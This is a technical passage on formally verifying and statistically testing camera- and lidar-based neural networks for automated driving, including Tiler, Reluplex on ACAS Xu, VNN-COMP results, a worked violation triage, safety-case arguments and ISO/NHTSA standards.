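Yang and Rinard's method, Tiler, needs a *state space*, which contains all the situations that matter, and an *observation process*, a formula for the images the camera can take in each of them. It has five steps:

1. Cut the state space into tiles that cover it completely.
2. Find the smallest and largest reference value on each tile, l and u.
3. Calculate a box that contains every image the camera could take from the tile, with a lowest and highest value for each pixel.
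4. Calculate limits l′ and u′ on the network's output for the whole box.
5. Bound the error on the tile by the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

The largest of these bounds holds for the whole state space. Overestimates are limited by u′ − l and underestimates by u − l′, so the braking car's limit of 3.75 m applies only to u′ − l.

Take the tile on which the stopped vehicle is between 30 and 32 m away. To keep the numbers small, suppose the network receives only the vehicle's apparent width x in pixels. For a vehicle 2 m wide and a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, x is 1,200 divided by the distance, so it lies between 37.5 and 40 on this tile. Let the network be

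> estimate = 32 − 2 · max(0, x − 38) + 2 · max(0, x − 39)

Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, the most common type of artificial neuron, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. The estimate is 32 m for widths up to 38 pixels, then falls to 30 m at 39 pixels and stays there. Its largest overestimate is 0.42 m, at 38 pixels, where the true distance is 31.58 m.

### Bounding the network's output

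Nobody can find the maximum this way for a network with thousands of neurons, so verification tools calculate an upper bound. The method that needs the least computation, *interval propagation*, calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. On the tile, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the estimate is at most 32 − 0 + 2 = 34 m. This bound is higher than the true maximum because the first neuron is 0 only when x is at most 38 and the second reaches 1 only at x = 40, so the two values can't occur together.

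*Linear relaxation* keeps track of this connection by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. On the tile, the second neuron is never more than 0.4 · (x − 37.5), and the first is never less than 0.4 · (x − 38). Putting both lines into the formula gives

> estimate ≤ 32 − 0.8 · (x − 38) + 0.8 · (x − 37.5) = 32.4

The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, not only 0.4, and the bound would still be valid. The tool searches for the slope that gives the lowest bound.

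*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x is at most 39, the second neuron is zero and the estimate is at most 32 m. If x is above 39, both neurons are active and the estimate is exactly 30 m. The upper bound is therefore 32 m, which is also the true maximum.

| Method | Estimate is at most | Overestimate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| interval propagation | 34 m | 4.0 m |
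| linear relaxation | 32.4 m | 2.4 m |
| branch and bound | 32 m | 2.0 m |
| branch and bound, four tiles of 0.5 m | 32 m | 0.81 m |
| actual maximum | 32 m | 0.42 m |

Interval propagation fails to prove the 3.75 m limit even though the network easily meets it. A bound above the limit therefore leaves the case undecided. The tool can report a violation only when it has a concrete input that breaks the limit.

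The 2 m that remain after branch and bound come from the size of the tile. Step 5 compares the highest estimate on the tile with the shortest true distance on it, even though they belong to different situations, so even a perfect network would get a bound of 2 m. Smaller tiles reduce this slack. Images add further slack because the box lets each pixel vary independently, so it contains images that no camera position could produce.

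Splitting takes a lot of computation because each neuron that may be either active or zero on the tile can double the number of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes the resulting exponential increase in the space a solver has to explore. Tools therefore stop splitting as soon as the bound is good enough.

### A camera above an idealised road

Yang and Rinard tried their method on a network that estimates where a camera is on a road. The camera can be up to 40 length units from the centre line, or about 2 m at the scale they suggest, and can be turned up to 60° to either side. The network takes 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images and has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons.

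The analysis divided the state space into 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units wide and 0.1° high, and solved four optimisation problems per tile. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It also sampled positions within each tile to estimate how large the error actually gets.

| | Sideways position | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|
| largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 4.08° |
| proven limit on every tile | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 7.13° |
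| proven limit on 99% of the state space | 2.65 units (13 cm) | not stated |

The true maximum error in position therefore lies between 46 and 63 cm. If the allowed deviation were 70 cm, the proof would show that the network meets it everywhere, and if it were 40 cm, sampling would already have found a violation. At 50 cm, the results would not settle whether the network meets the limit on some tiles. Since the tiles are equal in size, about 9,600 of them have a bound above 13 cm. The network does make large errors in most of the regions with large bounds, so the map of bounds also shows developers where to improve it.

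Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds but took longer in total. Tiles larger than 0.2 units also took longer, because more neurons in each problem could be either active or zero. The number of state variables limits the method more. If the height of the sun were added as a variable with 1,000 steps, the same computers would need about 15,000 hours, or 1.7 years. Yang and Rinard therefore expect the method to work well for problems with few state variables and a camera that a formula can describe precisely.

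### Collision avoidance with five inputs

Some components have few inputs to begin with. ACAS Xu, a relative of the ACAS X system from the stress tests, issues turn advisories to help an unmanned aircraft avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated a large table of scores for each possible advisory in each situation, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table in a prototype. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the relative position, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

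The table gives engineers a reference value for every situation it lists, which they don't have for camera networks. But checking a network against the table at its grid points doesn't show what the network does between them. *Reluplex* (2017) therefore introduced a solver that checks properties over continuous ranges of inputs. One property requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

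The solver looks for an input that breaks the property:

1. It writes the network, the input range and the *opposite* of the property as a set of equations and inequalities.
2. It solves the linear part with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and at first lets some neurons have outputs that don't match their inputs.
3. It repairs these mismatches one by one.
4. If repairs to a neuron keep failing, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it at zero.
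5. If it finds a consistent solution, that solution is a counterexample. If no case has one, the property holds.

A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so delaying the splits is essential. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the approach to convolutional networks, notes that many neurons never need a split. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound (its proofs are valid) and complete (given enough time, it settles every question). *Reluplex* reports that it handled networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could.

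The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard benchmark of 186 checks, which test four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition for verification tools, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

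Even 186 proofs would not have shown that the aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns one output at one moment. A collision develops over many advisories, each of which changes the next input. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed this closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory at once, and another aircraft that flew straight ahead. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found starting positions that led to collisions. A proof of safety therefore needs a property that covers the whole encounter.

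### Training with the tolerance built in

Developers can make a proof easier by training the network towards the limit they want to prove. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, builds an output tolerance Δ into the training of a network that finds the centre of the car's lane in a camera image. Δ can come from the contract between a car maker and its supplier, or from the variation in human labels. In a preliminary experiment, when people labelled the lane centre twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, their two labels often differed by 10 pixels.

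In ordinary training, the loss grows with any deviation from the label. In Cheng's version, the loss is zero within the tolerance, and outside it grows with the square of the distance to the tolerance's edge. With a label of 360 and Δ = 10, a prediction of 368 has a loss of 0 instead of 64, and a prediction of 380 has a loss of 100 instead of 400. Training is therefore driven by predictions outside the tolerance, not by those that are already good enough.

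The next stage adds the proof. For each training image, the program takes the values in a layer close to the output, lets each vary by up to κ, and calculates limits on the prediction by interval propagation. The loss depends on how far these limits extend beyond the tolerance Δ on either side of the label. If an image is labelled 30 m, Δ is 3 m and the limits are 28 and 34 m, the upper limit is 1 m too high and the lower limit is within the tolerance. The loss function averages the two excesses, 1 m and 0 m, and squares the result, 0.5 m. When the loss for an image is zero, the output is within Δ of the label for every image whose values in that layer each differ from the training image's by at most κ.

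Starting the calculation at a layer near the output means it takes little compute, however many layers come before. But nobody knows which changes to a real image, such as added fog, keep the values at that layer within κ.

Cheng trained 20 networks on public highway images, took the best six and trained them further with Δ = 10 and κ = 0.01. Average performance stayed about the same. Cheng then measured how strong a harmful change to the image had to be to shift a perfect prediction by 80 pixels. For some networks, a large share of the images needed a stronger change than before, while for others the extra training made little difference.

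Cheng also mentions that the loss never approaches zero in practice. The theorem for the whole training set requires a loss of exactly zero, so the guarantee applies only around the individual images whose own loss is zero. Because the loss is an average, it can be small while a few images are still far outside the tolerance. Cheng concedes that even if the loss were zero for the whole training set, the proof would not cover situations in the operational design domain that are far from the training data.

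### When a classifier defines the region

Many requirements, such as "if the road bends to the right, never steer far to the left", concern images that nobody can describe pixel by pixel. Trying to prove such a requirement for all possible images doesn't help, because the solver always finds counterexamples that experts reject as irrelevant, such as images without texture.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used a second network to define the region. They studied a standby network from the car maker Audi that turns camera images into the next point the car should drive to. They trained a small classifier to recognise images of a right-hand bend from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers. The solver then searches for values in that layer for which the classifier detects a right-hand bend but the Audi network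 steers far to the left.

The search covers only the region that the training images occupied, to exclude meaningless values. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the proof assumes they always stay within that range. A monitor in the car raises a warning if a value falls outside it. Ranges for single neurons were often too coarse, so the researchers also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

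They proved that the network never steers far to the left in a right-hand bend, but could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, and they suspect a weakness in the network itself. For other conditions, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance, apparently because the last layers no longer contain that information.

The proof also doesn't cover bends the classifier misses. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend but the classifier doesn't report one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee then holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images the classifier missed. If 5% of images show such a bend and the classifier misses 2% of them, γ is 0.1%, which is 20 times the braking car's violation target of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Not every missed bend leads to an error, but the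 proof doesn't exclude errors on these images. Showing that γ is below the target would take about 60,000 independent images without a missed bend, which is the kind of statistical test the proof was meant to replace.

### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verification tools on the same questions and on hardware of equal cost. The results below are from α,β-CROWN, which won the sixth edition and combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that edition. The organisers scheduled the seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon.

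| Network | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| distance estimator with image generator | distance and 4 hidden variables | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | position, heading and 2 hidden variables | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | from 1 pixel to all 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
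| simplified YOLO object detector, 52 by 52 pixels | pixel values | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| two small vision transformers | every pixel, by 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | every pixel, by 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool resolved all 18 questions about VGG-16 but left 75 open for transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, although its developers, who proposed the transformer questions, had already removed the easiest ones. The size of the region matters too. A change of 1/255 is one brightness level per pixel, which is hardly visible and far smaller than the effect of rain.

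The distance estimator is the example most like the braking car. A generator network draws an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. Each of the 21 questions is whether, for every input distance in a given range, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range, much as on one of Yang and Rinard's tiles. Twelve of the questions have counterexamples, so such limits cannot be assumed to hold without proof.

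The tools also make mistakes. For one benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team wrote 50 questions that all have a counterexample. Its own tool found all 50, but two others falsely claimed proofs for 12 and 18 of the questions. Rounding is another problem. The same counterexample sometimes broke a property on one computer and met it on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of the 190 proofs that the tool NNV had claimed for an image classifier turned out to be wrong. NNV's methods include a statistical one without a full guarantee. For the braking car, a developer can allow for rounding by requiring a bound a millimetre below the limit. Catching bugs takes a second tool or a written proof that another program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues suggest as a long-term goal.

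Since then, progress has mostly been in the speed of the tools. Davis (2026) and five co-authors improve the choice of where to split by looking ahead at the consequences, and report consistent speedups for α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the tool used in the taxiway stress test. Faster splitting helps with the open questions in the table, but it doesn't provide a formula for the images a camera produces in the rain.

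### A proof about a camera model

The road in Yang and Rinard's model has a black sky, no texture, no shadows and no other vehicles, and each pixel gets its brightness from a single point on the road. The 63 cm limit is proven for this simplified road. A real camera adds noise, glare and dirt, and a wet road reflects light in ways the formula leaves out. An image generator is a more detailed model, but it learns from recorded images, and a proof about its output doesn't cover images it cannot produce. Critics can fairly object that such a proof replaces uncertainty about the network with uncertainty about the camera model.

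The sensor model can be more convincing for sensors other than cameras. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) presents a method for proving that a robot steered by lidar meets a safety requirement in closed loop. The method also needs a formula for the sensor, but lidar measures distances to surfaces, which can be calculated from the geometry of the room. ACAS Xu needs no model of image formation, and engineers can allow for sensor errors by widening the input ranges.

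Defenders of the method reply that a proof removes doubt about what the network does between the test points, and leaves a question about the camera that engineers can test separately. They can photograph a real road from known positions and check whether each image lies in the box for its tile. If 3,000 independent images all do, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of images taken in the same conditions fall outside their boxes. The proven error limit holds for every image inside its box.

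This reply is weaker than it looks for a single version of a network, because anyone who has 3,000 images with known positions can also run the network on them and measure its errors directly. That supports much the same statistical claim without a camera model. The proof is more useful when the network changes. Retraining makes the direct measurement out of date, and reusing the same images weakens it. The check of the camera model doesn't involve the network, so it remains valid, and the developers only have to repeat the 15-hour calculation.

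The boxes must be wide enough to contain real images, though. All 1,024 pixels must lie within their ranges, and a speck of dirt can push one out. Wider ranges contain more real images but loosen the limits on the output, perhaps until they exceed the allowed deviation. Nobody in these studies has shown a box for a camera network outside a laboratory that is both wide enough to contain real images and narrow enough to prove a useful limit.

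## Handling violations and deciding on release

When a test case breaks the limit, the team has to understand it before deciding what to change. Cheap checks come first, because any of them may settle the matter:

1. Check the reference value.
2. Check whether the case lies in the operational design domain (ODD).
3. Replay the case in closed loop to see what the vehicle would have done.
4. Find the condition that triggers the error.
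5. Search nearby cases for larger errors.
6. Estimate how often the condition occurs in real operation.

A case outside the ODD doesn't violate the requirement. But if the system was switched on at the time, the vehicle failed to detect that it had left its ODD, which is a separate fault. The team shouldn't narrow the ODD during triage to exclude a violation, since narrowing it is a remedy with its own drawbacks.

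### A pale van in low sun

Suppose the developers of the braking car plan to test it on 60,000 recorded approaches and allow no violations, which would limit the violation probability to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. Among the first 15,000 approaches, they find one violation. At 15 m/s on a dry road, the car reports a distance of 32 m when a pale van is only 27.1 m away. The overestimate of 4.9 m is 1.31 times the allowed 3.75 m. (The test results in this example are invented.)

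The reference distance comes from a lidar accurate to 0.3 m, so the true overestimate is at least 4.6 m. An engineer confirms that the lidar points lie on the van and not on something in front of it. The sun was straight ahead, 7° above the horizon, but the ODD covers dry roads in daylight at up to 15 m/s and sets no minimum height for the sun. The violation is therefore real and inside the ODD.

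In the replay, the car needs 26.25 m to stop, so it comes to rest 0.85 m from the van. It breaks the 2 m requirement but doesn't hit anything.

To find the cause, the team edits the images. A regenerated copy with no changes gives an overestimate of 4.8 m, so the editing process has little effect on the error. Raising the sun to 25° reduces the error to 0.9 m, and painting the van dark reduces it to 1.2 m. The large error therefore requires both the low sun and the pale van. Abrecht and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 uses the term *triggering condition* for circumstances like these, which activate an existing weakness in the component.

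A search of nearby scenes then finds an overestimate of 7.2 m. With that error, the car has 24.8 m to stop and hits the van at about 4 m/s. If the team had stopped after the replay, it would have classified the case as harmless.

The last step is to estimate exposure, which is how often these conditions occur together. About 1% of approaches are towards a sun less than 10° above the horizon, and 5% of stopped vehicles are pale vans. If the two are unrelated, about one approach in 2,000 has both. The combination may be more common if delivery vans tend to stop early in the morning, so the team should also count how often it occurs.

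To measure how often the detector fails in this condition, the team records 200 randomly chosen approaches to pale vans in low sun. The error exceeds the limit in 80 of them. The violation probability from this cause alone is therefore 0.4/2,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is four times the target. At that rate, 15,000 approaches would contain three such violations on average, so finding one is not surprising.

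### What the remedies cost

The car can't go on the road in this form. The team has six options:

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| retrain with pale vans in low sun | unknown until tested | new data and a full retest of the detector |
| add radar and brake when either sensor reports 32 m | both sensors must fail | hardware and more braking for ghosts |
| raise the trigger distance to 36 m | allowed deviation rises to 7.75 m | car stops 9.75 m from the other vehicle with perfect perception |
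| remove low sun from the ODD | no exposure | no service towards a low sun |
| detect low sun and slow to 13 m/s | allowed deviation rises to 9.42 m | slower trips at some hours |
| accept the violations | none | only possible if the rate is within the target |

Retraining is the obvious response to a violation, but its side effects are hard to predict. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding training data for a rare case can change performance on other cases, and that two networks with the same score can have completely different weaknesses.

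Suppose radar is added and also overestimates by too much in 1% of the approaches where the camera fails. The rate from this cause then falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The 1% has to be estimated from those approaches, because radar's average failure rate would not account for causes that affect both sensors.

Raising the trigger makes the car more sensitive to underestimates. At a true distance of 50 m, the limit for underestimates falls from 18 m to 14 m.

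Narrowing the ODD or slowing down works only if the car can detect the condition. Low sun is easy to detect because a clock, a map and the car's heading give the sun's position without a camera. Patchy fog is much harder. A monitor could use the detector's own confidence, but Abrecht and colleagues note that networks' confidence values are usually poorly calibrated, especially on data unlike the training data, which is where a monitor is most needed. Monitors also make mistakes; for example, SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar objects rejected real pedestrians.

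The team decides to slow the car to 13 m/s whenever it drives towards a sun below 12°, and to retrain the detector for a later version. The detector hasn't changed yet, so the team can reuse the recorded errors. None of the 200 recorded approaches has an overestimate above the new limit of 9.42 m, so at 95% confidence at most 1.5% of such approaches would exceed it. Multiplying this by the exposure of one in 2,000 gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 15% of the target.

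### Why repairing the failed cases proves little

Even when one weakness is shown to be under control, the number of others remains unknown. Suppose a detector has 100 separate weaknesses, each of which causes a violation in one approach in 100,000, for a total violation probability of 10⁻³ per approach. A test of 15,000 approaches would produce about 15 violations and reveal about 14 of the weaknesses.

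The developers repair all 14 perfectly and rerun the same test, which now shows no violations. The true violation probability is still 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ because 86 weaknesses remain. The rerun could not have found them, since none occurs in these 15,000 approaches. Applying the 3/n rule to the rerun therefore gives an upper limit that is too low, 2 × 10⁻⁴. A new set of the same size would contain about 13 violations.

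The first test does contain a warning. A statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the probability of meeting a cause nobody has seen yet:

> probability of an unseen cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / number of cases

In this example, about 13 weaknesses appear exactly once, and 13/15,000 is close to the true value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. If most violations have different causes, many more causes are probably still hidden. Repairs are more likely to help when the same few causes keep returning. The pale van was one cause seen once in 15,000 approaches, which gives an estimate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. An estimate from one case is very rough, but the team has no reason to think the van was the only problem.

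The failed cases are still worth keeping as a regression test. If one fails again, either the repair didn't work or a later change undid it. Passing them all shows only that the known faults are gone.

To make a claim about operation again, the team needs cases it did not use in the repair. In the example, 45,000 of the planned 60,000 approaches are still sealed, so the team needs 15,000 new ones to replace those it has opened. If it had planned from the start to allow one violation, it would have needed about 95,000 approaches.

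New recordings are not necessarily independent of the training data. Abrecht and colleagues describe how almost identical images from one sequence can end up in both the training set and the test set, or how both sets can come from the same part of a city. Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, avoids this by assigning each city to only one of its sets. Abrecht and colleagues also cite work on competitions in which developers never see the test set but submit many versions of their models to be scored on it. This repeated use doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong choice of model, but it can make the measured performance unreliable. A team can therefore keep using an old test set to choose between versions, but should not cite the error rate measured on it in a release decision.

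### Correcting perception while the car drives

Another remedy is to correct the detector's output during the drive without changing the detector. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* does this by inverting a perception contract. The contract gives the possible outputs for each true state, so inverting it gives the possible true states for each output, which the correction requires.

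The researchers drove a simulated car for three hours in varied weather and collected 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They trained a Bayesian neural network on these pairs. Its weights are random, so querying it repeatedly with the same perception output gives a set of possible states. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. If the braking car's detector reported 33 m and the set ran from 27 to 34 m, the car would brake as if the distance were 27 m.

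The corrected car provably stays safe if the set always contains the true state and if an action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in every less risky one. The second assumption is reasonable for braking but harder to justify for steering. A car that may be half a metre to the left or right of the lane centre can't correct for both, and correcting for the wrong one moves it further from the centre.

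The test ran a lane-keeping cruise control in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the real perception networks only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended with a collision or the car outside its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The corrected car took 2.8% longer on average than a car with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer.

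The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to moments when the true state lay outside the learned set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The results for each controller suggest that the choice of controller also mattered. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with the simplest controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with a third. Since the true state was outside the set in almost 9% of the test data, such moments probably occurred in many of the successful runs too, and some controllers handled them better. The correction reduces risk, but it can't support a claim of 5 × 10⁻⁵ when the assumption behind it fails almost 9% of the time.

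### How the evidence enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Such arguments often lack a link between a component's performance and the safety of the whole system. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites a template with a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

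Their own template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), fills this gap with *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each one combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern, the argument multiplies three upper limits:

> crash rate ≤ exposure to the scenario × chance of the error pattern in it × chance that the pattern causes a crash

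It then adds up the results for all patterns, plus an allowance for unidentified ones. The chance of the error pattern can also be split by conditions that affect only perception, such as lighting or crowding. The pale van in low sun would be one such condition, with its own exposure and test data.

Salay and colleagues worked through an example similar to the braking car. A car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle, which it detects with PointPillars, a lidar detector, at 10 frames a second. They found by calculation and simulation that interrupting the braking for 0.48 s, or five frames, can be enough to cause a crash. The tracker loses a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames.

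| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| miss rate assumed, with a margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| largest share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| contribution to the total | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection, with an intersection every 500 m, and derive a probability limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The car covers only 1.11 m in a frame, so the total is about 10⁻⁴ per approach, which allows a crash every 5,000 km or so. The true rate may be much lower, since the assumptions about exposure and about which misses cause a crash are pessimistic. Still, an assessor should convert any per-frame limit into a rate per kilometre or hour before accepting it.

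The crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, even though the detector missed fewer vehicles in them, because the team tested only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide margin for sampling error. If the team tested as many crowded frames as normal ones and measured the same miss rate, the total would fall almost ninefold with no change to the detector. Tracing the argument from top to bottom shows where more testing would help most.

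This calculation again assumes independence, treating the 55 frames as separate trials. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like that, the limit per approach would be about 11 times too low.

ISCaP also limits the work after retraining. According to Salay and colleagues, only the miss rates per frame need to be measured again, while the scenarios, exposure and test data stay the same. However, after a network is retrained, its misses may cluster differently, so the team should also recheck the step from frames to approaches.

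### What the standards ask

The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification, such as a missing rule for low sun, and from shortfalls in performance, such as an overestimated distance. ISO describes it as a general argument framework with guidance on design, testing and operation, so the manufacturer still has to choose the allowed deviation and the acceptable violation probability.

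The standard addresses rare conditions by distinguishing between known and unknown scenarios. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field, both to check that estimate and to find new risks. Monitoring is necessary because of cases like electric scooters. Many data sets don't include them, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians, although the riders move much faster than people on foot. ISO is preparing a second edition, which was a working draft as of 3 July 2026.

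ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in series-production road vehicles. It covers the risk of dangerous vehicle behaviour from causes including inadequate outputs of AI components. According to ISO, it describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of no unreasonable risk, and focuses on machine learning without detailing methods such as deep neural networks. A worst-case error limit would fit under the headings for metrics and threshold design, deriving safety requirements, and data in the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft. ISO moved the document to stage 90.92 ("to be revised") on 10 February 2026.

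The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a press release from July 2026, announces a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up the first such standards, as well as the first update of the agency's technical guidance since 2017. At the same time, the agency granted the robotaxi company Zoox an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, so commercial service will expand before the standards exist.

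According to the federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), NHTSA expects to identify behaviours that automated vehicles must master and to assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It also plans metrics to predict and track safety outcomes for each behaviour. The work is at the pre-rule stage, and the agenda gives October 2026 as the date for an advance notice asking for public comment. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), an overview dated 19 November, covers a proposal on lighting for automated vehicles and a December workshop on automated driving, but doesn't mention such a notice.

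If a test is made repeatable by fixing and publishing its scenarios, manufacturers can repair their systems until they pass, and a pass is then no stronger evidence than rerunning an old test set. A regulator could keep the procedure repeatable but use new cases by publishing the range of each parameter, such as speed, sun height and type of vehicle, and drawing the actual values at random on the day of the test.

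An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that the new standards should also cover situations where ordinary rules don't apply, such as when a police officer waves traffic through against the signal. The author wants manufacturers to identify these situations in advance and show what the vehicle does when its confidence drops. This requirement would complement a worst-case error limit, which applies only where someone has defined the correct output.

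### Questions for an assessor

- Who set the allowed deviation, the number of cases and the number of permitted violations, and did they do so before the first run?
- How does the test count an object that the component never reported?
- How many independent encounters does the test set contain, and how many come from each rare condition in the ODD?
- How many versions of the component have run on this test set, and who has seen the failed cases?
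- What caused each violation, and how many of the causes appeared only once?
- Where do the exposure figures come from, and do they describe the roads on which the vehicle will operate?
- Which steps of the argument assume that errors are independent, and how much would the result change if they weren't?
- How does the vehicle recognise that it is leaving its ODD, and what does it do then?
- Which changes to the detector, the planner or the sensors would make the results out of date?
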